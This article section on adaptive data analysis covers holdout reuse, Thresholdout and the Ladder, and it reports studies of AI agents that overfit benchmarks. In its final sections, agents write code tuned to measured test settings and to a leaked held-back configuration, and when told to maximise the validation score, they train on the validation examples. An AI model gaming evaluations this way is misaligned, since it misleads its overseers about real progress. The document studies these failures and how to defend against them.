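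Suppose the holdout set has 5,000 records and the first 400 guesses have passed. By Hoeffding's inequality, the tolerance for the next query is about 0.041, so a guess with a width of 0.1 passes if it is within 0.059 of the holdout answer. One earlier failure would raise the tolerance to about 0.052.

Rogers and colleagues tested the method with up to 40,000 queries. Most were random and fixed in advance, but those at perfect-square positions (4, 9, 16 and so on) combined earlier answers in a harmful way. When Gaussian noise was used to produce the guesses, the method answered roughly a hundred times as many queries as the best proven bound for Gaussian noise allowed. It outperformed data splitting once the dataset had about 2,000 records. With 30,000 records, only four guesses failed in 40,000 queries, and the certified widths were almost always within a factor of two of the true error.

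These results depend on a fairly mild analyst, who asks about 200 harmful queries out of 40,000, and on settings that Rogers and colleagues tuned for her. Against a more aggressive analyst, more guesses would fail and the intervals would widen. With 8,000 or more records, guesses from Thresholdout allowed nearly a hundred times as many queries as guesses from Gaussian noise did.

### Thresholdout

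Thresholdout protects a holdout set while the analyst works freely with a separate training set. For each query, it computes the average on each set. If the two averages differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training average. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops when the budget runs out.

An analyst whose findings hold up therefore receives exact training averages and uses none of the budget. Only queries that overfit the training set receive noisy answers. According to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of queries that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size.

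The same paper tests Thresholdout on random data. The training and holdout sets each have 10,000 records with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label. The analyst picks the attributes that correlate best with the label on the training set, keeps those that show the same correlation on the holdout set, and combines them into a classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier's measured accuracy on an ordinary holdout set is above 63%, although its true accuracy is 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stays within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy. When 20 of the attributes carry a weak signal, the analyst still finds a good classifier.

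The experiment uses a threshold of 0.04 and less noise than the proof requires. It also uses far less data than the theorem needs. For 400 queries, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.6 million holdout records to allow for even one overfitted query. The evidence that Thresholdout works well at ordinary sample sizes therefore comes from experiments.

### The Ladder

A leaderboard can work with even less feedback, because contestants mainly need to know whether they have beaten the best score so far. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a mechanism that releases a new score only if it improves on the previous best by more than a fixed step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise, the mechanism repeats the previous best score.

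Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a step of 0.05 the reported best score can improve only about 20 times. A contestant learns only when those improvements came and what the rounded scores were. As in Guess and Check, a union bound over the possible histories limits the error, which grows only like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For 10,000 test examples and 400 submissions, the reported best score is within about 0.16 of the true best with 95% confidence, by the theorem.

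The Ladder adds no noise. It avoids the limits on deterministic mechanisms by solving an easier problem, in which it estimates a submission's quality only if the submission improves on the previous best.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with a leaderboard version of the sign-weighted attack. The attacker submits k random lists of labels, keeps the ones that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them. On 4,000 test labels, Kaggle's usual method of reporting every score to five decimals gave the final list a strongly inflated score. The Ladder's bias stayed within the range expected for the best of k random lists. After each improvement, another random list is much less likely to beat the new record, so the attacker collects only about log k useful lists.

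They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, with a few swaps among the top ten that were not statistically significant. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest contestants but not that they needed it.

### Most analysts are not adversaries

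In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), Zrnic and Hardt note that critics often call worst-case guarantees too pessimistic, because typical analysts aren't trying to overfit. They model an analyst's knowledge as a system that changes with each answer and produces the next query. They restrict how this system can behave, for example by assuming that the analyst gradually forgets old answers. As the restriction weakens, their bounds move smoothly from the non-adaptive rate to the fully adaptive one.

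Forgetting older answers limits how much an analyst can overfit. An analyst who combines 400 exact answers can create a bias of 20σ, or 0.2 in the running example. If she can use only the last ten answers, the limit is √10σ, or about 0.03, provided that her recent queries don't carry the older answers forward. The model also covers gradient descent in several settings, which may explain why that method overfits less than one would expect given its many adaptive steps. Rogers and colleagues object that these bounds are usable only if somebody can check that the analyst fits the model.

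Studies of reused test sets support the critics. Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2015 that Kaggle's public and final scores frequently revealed significant overfitting, but larger studies in 2019 found much less. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two of them. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections. Accuracy dropped noticeably on the new images, but models that did better on the old test sets generally also did better on the new ones. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in over a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes these results as deeply surprising.

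Several things could explain this. Competing models often make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions may amount to far fewer different queries. Tests with many classes are harder to overfit than yes/no tests. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Kaggle also limits how often contestants may submit, so its contests don't show what would happen with unlimited access.

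If overfitting is this rare, adding noise to every score gives up a lot of precision for little benefit. When two classifiers disagree on 2% of 10,000 test examples, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is only about 0.0014, because most of their errors cancel when they are compared on the same examples. Adding noise with the usual variance of 0.0005 to each score raises that standard error to about 0.032, which is enough to hide an improvement of one percentage point that exact scores would clearly show.

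### Automated searches and AI agents

Software can query a validation set far more often than people do, and may use it differently. The oldest example is hyperparameter search, which tries many settings of a learning algorithm and keeps the one with the best validation score. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), reanalysed a large collection of such searches and found no overfitting to the validation set in about 60% of them. In the rest, the overfitting was usually mild, but sometimes the search ended with a worse model than it started with.

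AI agents that run their own machine learning experiments have so far overfit little from scores alone. Bertran and colleagues had Claude-based agents develop models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, with up to several hundred attempts per task. Scores on the validation set and on an untouched holdout set stayed close throughout. When the agents learned only whether each model beat the previous best, a one-bit version of the Ladder, they did as well or slightly better on all eight tasks.

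They also tested a possible reason, which Arora and Zhang proposed in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). If a short description can recreate a model, the model can't contain much information about the test set. For each improvement, one agent compressed the winning strategy into at most 32 tokens (word pieces), and a fresh agent rebuilt the model from that description and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model scored better than the original or within 5% of it.

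The one-bit feedback also gives useful guarantees. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are only about 14 million possible histories at the last improvement. The resulting 95% intervals on the five classification tasks were between ±0.6 and ±2.5 percentage points, and the observed gaps between validation and holdout accuracy were at most 1.9 points. Under the usual formula, the Gaussian noise added to each of 50 scores on a validation set of 5,000 examples would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, as large as the biggest observed gap.

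Earlier work had reported that agents overfit during long searches. One study found that choosing final entries by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of Kaggle attempts that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem to inconsistent evaluation. Its agents had been scoring their own work on changing splits of the data, so lucky splits and faulty code could look like progress. On 30 Kaggle contests, agents that evaluated themselves reached the 57th percentile of the human leaderboard after 24 hours and were slightly lower after 72. When a separate program scored every entry on the same hidden data, agents rose from the 72nd percentile at 24 hours to the 76th at 72 hours.

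Choosing the final entry on data that the search had never used made almost no difference, which suggests that the agents hadn't overfitted the hidden data. The result also points to a drawback of added noise, since a search that keeps the best of many noisy scores tends to keep entries whose scores were improved by chance. Gaussian noise would cause the same problem, although its size would be known. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

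Deliberate attacks show how much room there is for overfitting. Allouah and Duchi attacked snapshots of four benchmarks that score language models on several tasks. The attacker submits thousands of "routers", each of which sends every test question to one of two models at random, and then takes a majority vote among the routers that did well. They compared a leaderboard that reveals only new records in the overall score with one that reveals each router's task scores unless an earlier submission beat it on every task.

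| Average over four benchmarks | Overall records only | Scores by task |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between reused and fresh test questions (90th percentile) | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Attacker ranks first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones | 49% of trials | 95% of trials |

On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the share of false winners rose from under 1% to 99%. With several criteria, a submission can be the best in many ways, so responding only to clear improvements protects much less. Most of the attacks used 32,768 submissions, a lot for a human team but easy to automate. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes such errors.

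The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore strengthens the case for limiting what a benchmark reveals, especially when it reports many criteria to developers with a lot to gain. It barely strengthens the case for adding Gaussian noise to every score, because the agents that behaved well didn't need it, and one-bit feedback gave them a guarantee without reducing their performance.

### Failures that noise cannot fix

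Some scores are inflated for reasons other than chance features of the sample. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models write programs for graphics chips in a loop that kept each new version if it ran faster on a set of test configurations. In 16 of the 53 searches that produced a clear speed-up, there was no comparable gain on a configuration held back until the end.

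Gallego attributes nine of these failures to programs tuned to the settings in the test. One program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the measured settings but slightly slower on the new one. Two more programs gave wrong results outside the measured settings, three used strategies that suited only the measured cases, and two had reached the limits of the hardware. Noise in the timings would not have prevented the tuning, because the models had information about which settings mattered and the gains were far too large for modest noise to hide.

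In three tasks, the instructions accidentally disclosed the held-back configuration. Four winning programs contained code written specifically for it and passed the final check. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the searches, this code no longer appeared. In one case, the apparent speed-up on the held-back configuration fell from 2.3 times to 0.7 times, a slowdown.

Bertran and colleagues produced a similar failure on purpose. They gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. The agents often trained on those examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Added noise limits what an analyst can learn from the answers to her queries, so it offers no protection once she has the examples themselves. It also can't help if a language model saw the test questions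 during its original training. Bertran and colleagues could not fully rule this out for their agents, and suggest repeating the experiments on data collected after the model's training ended.
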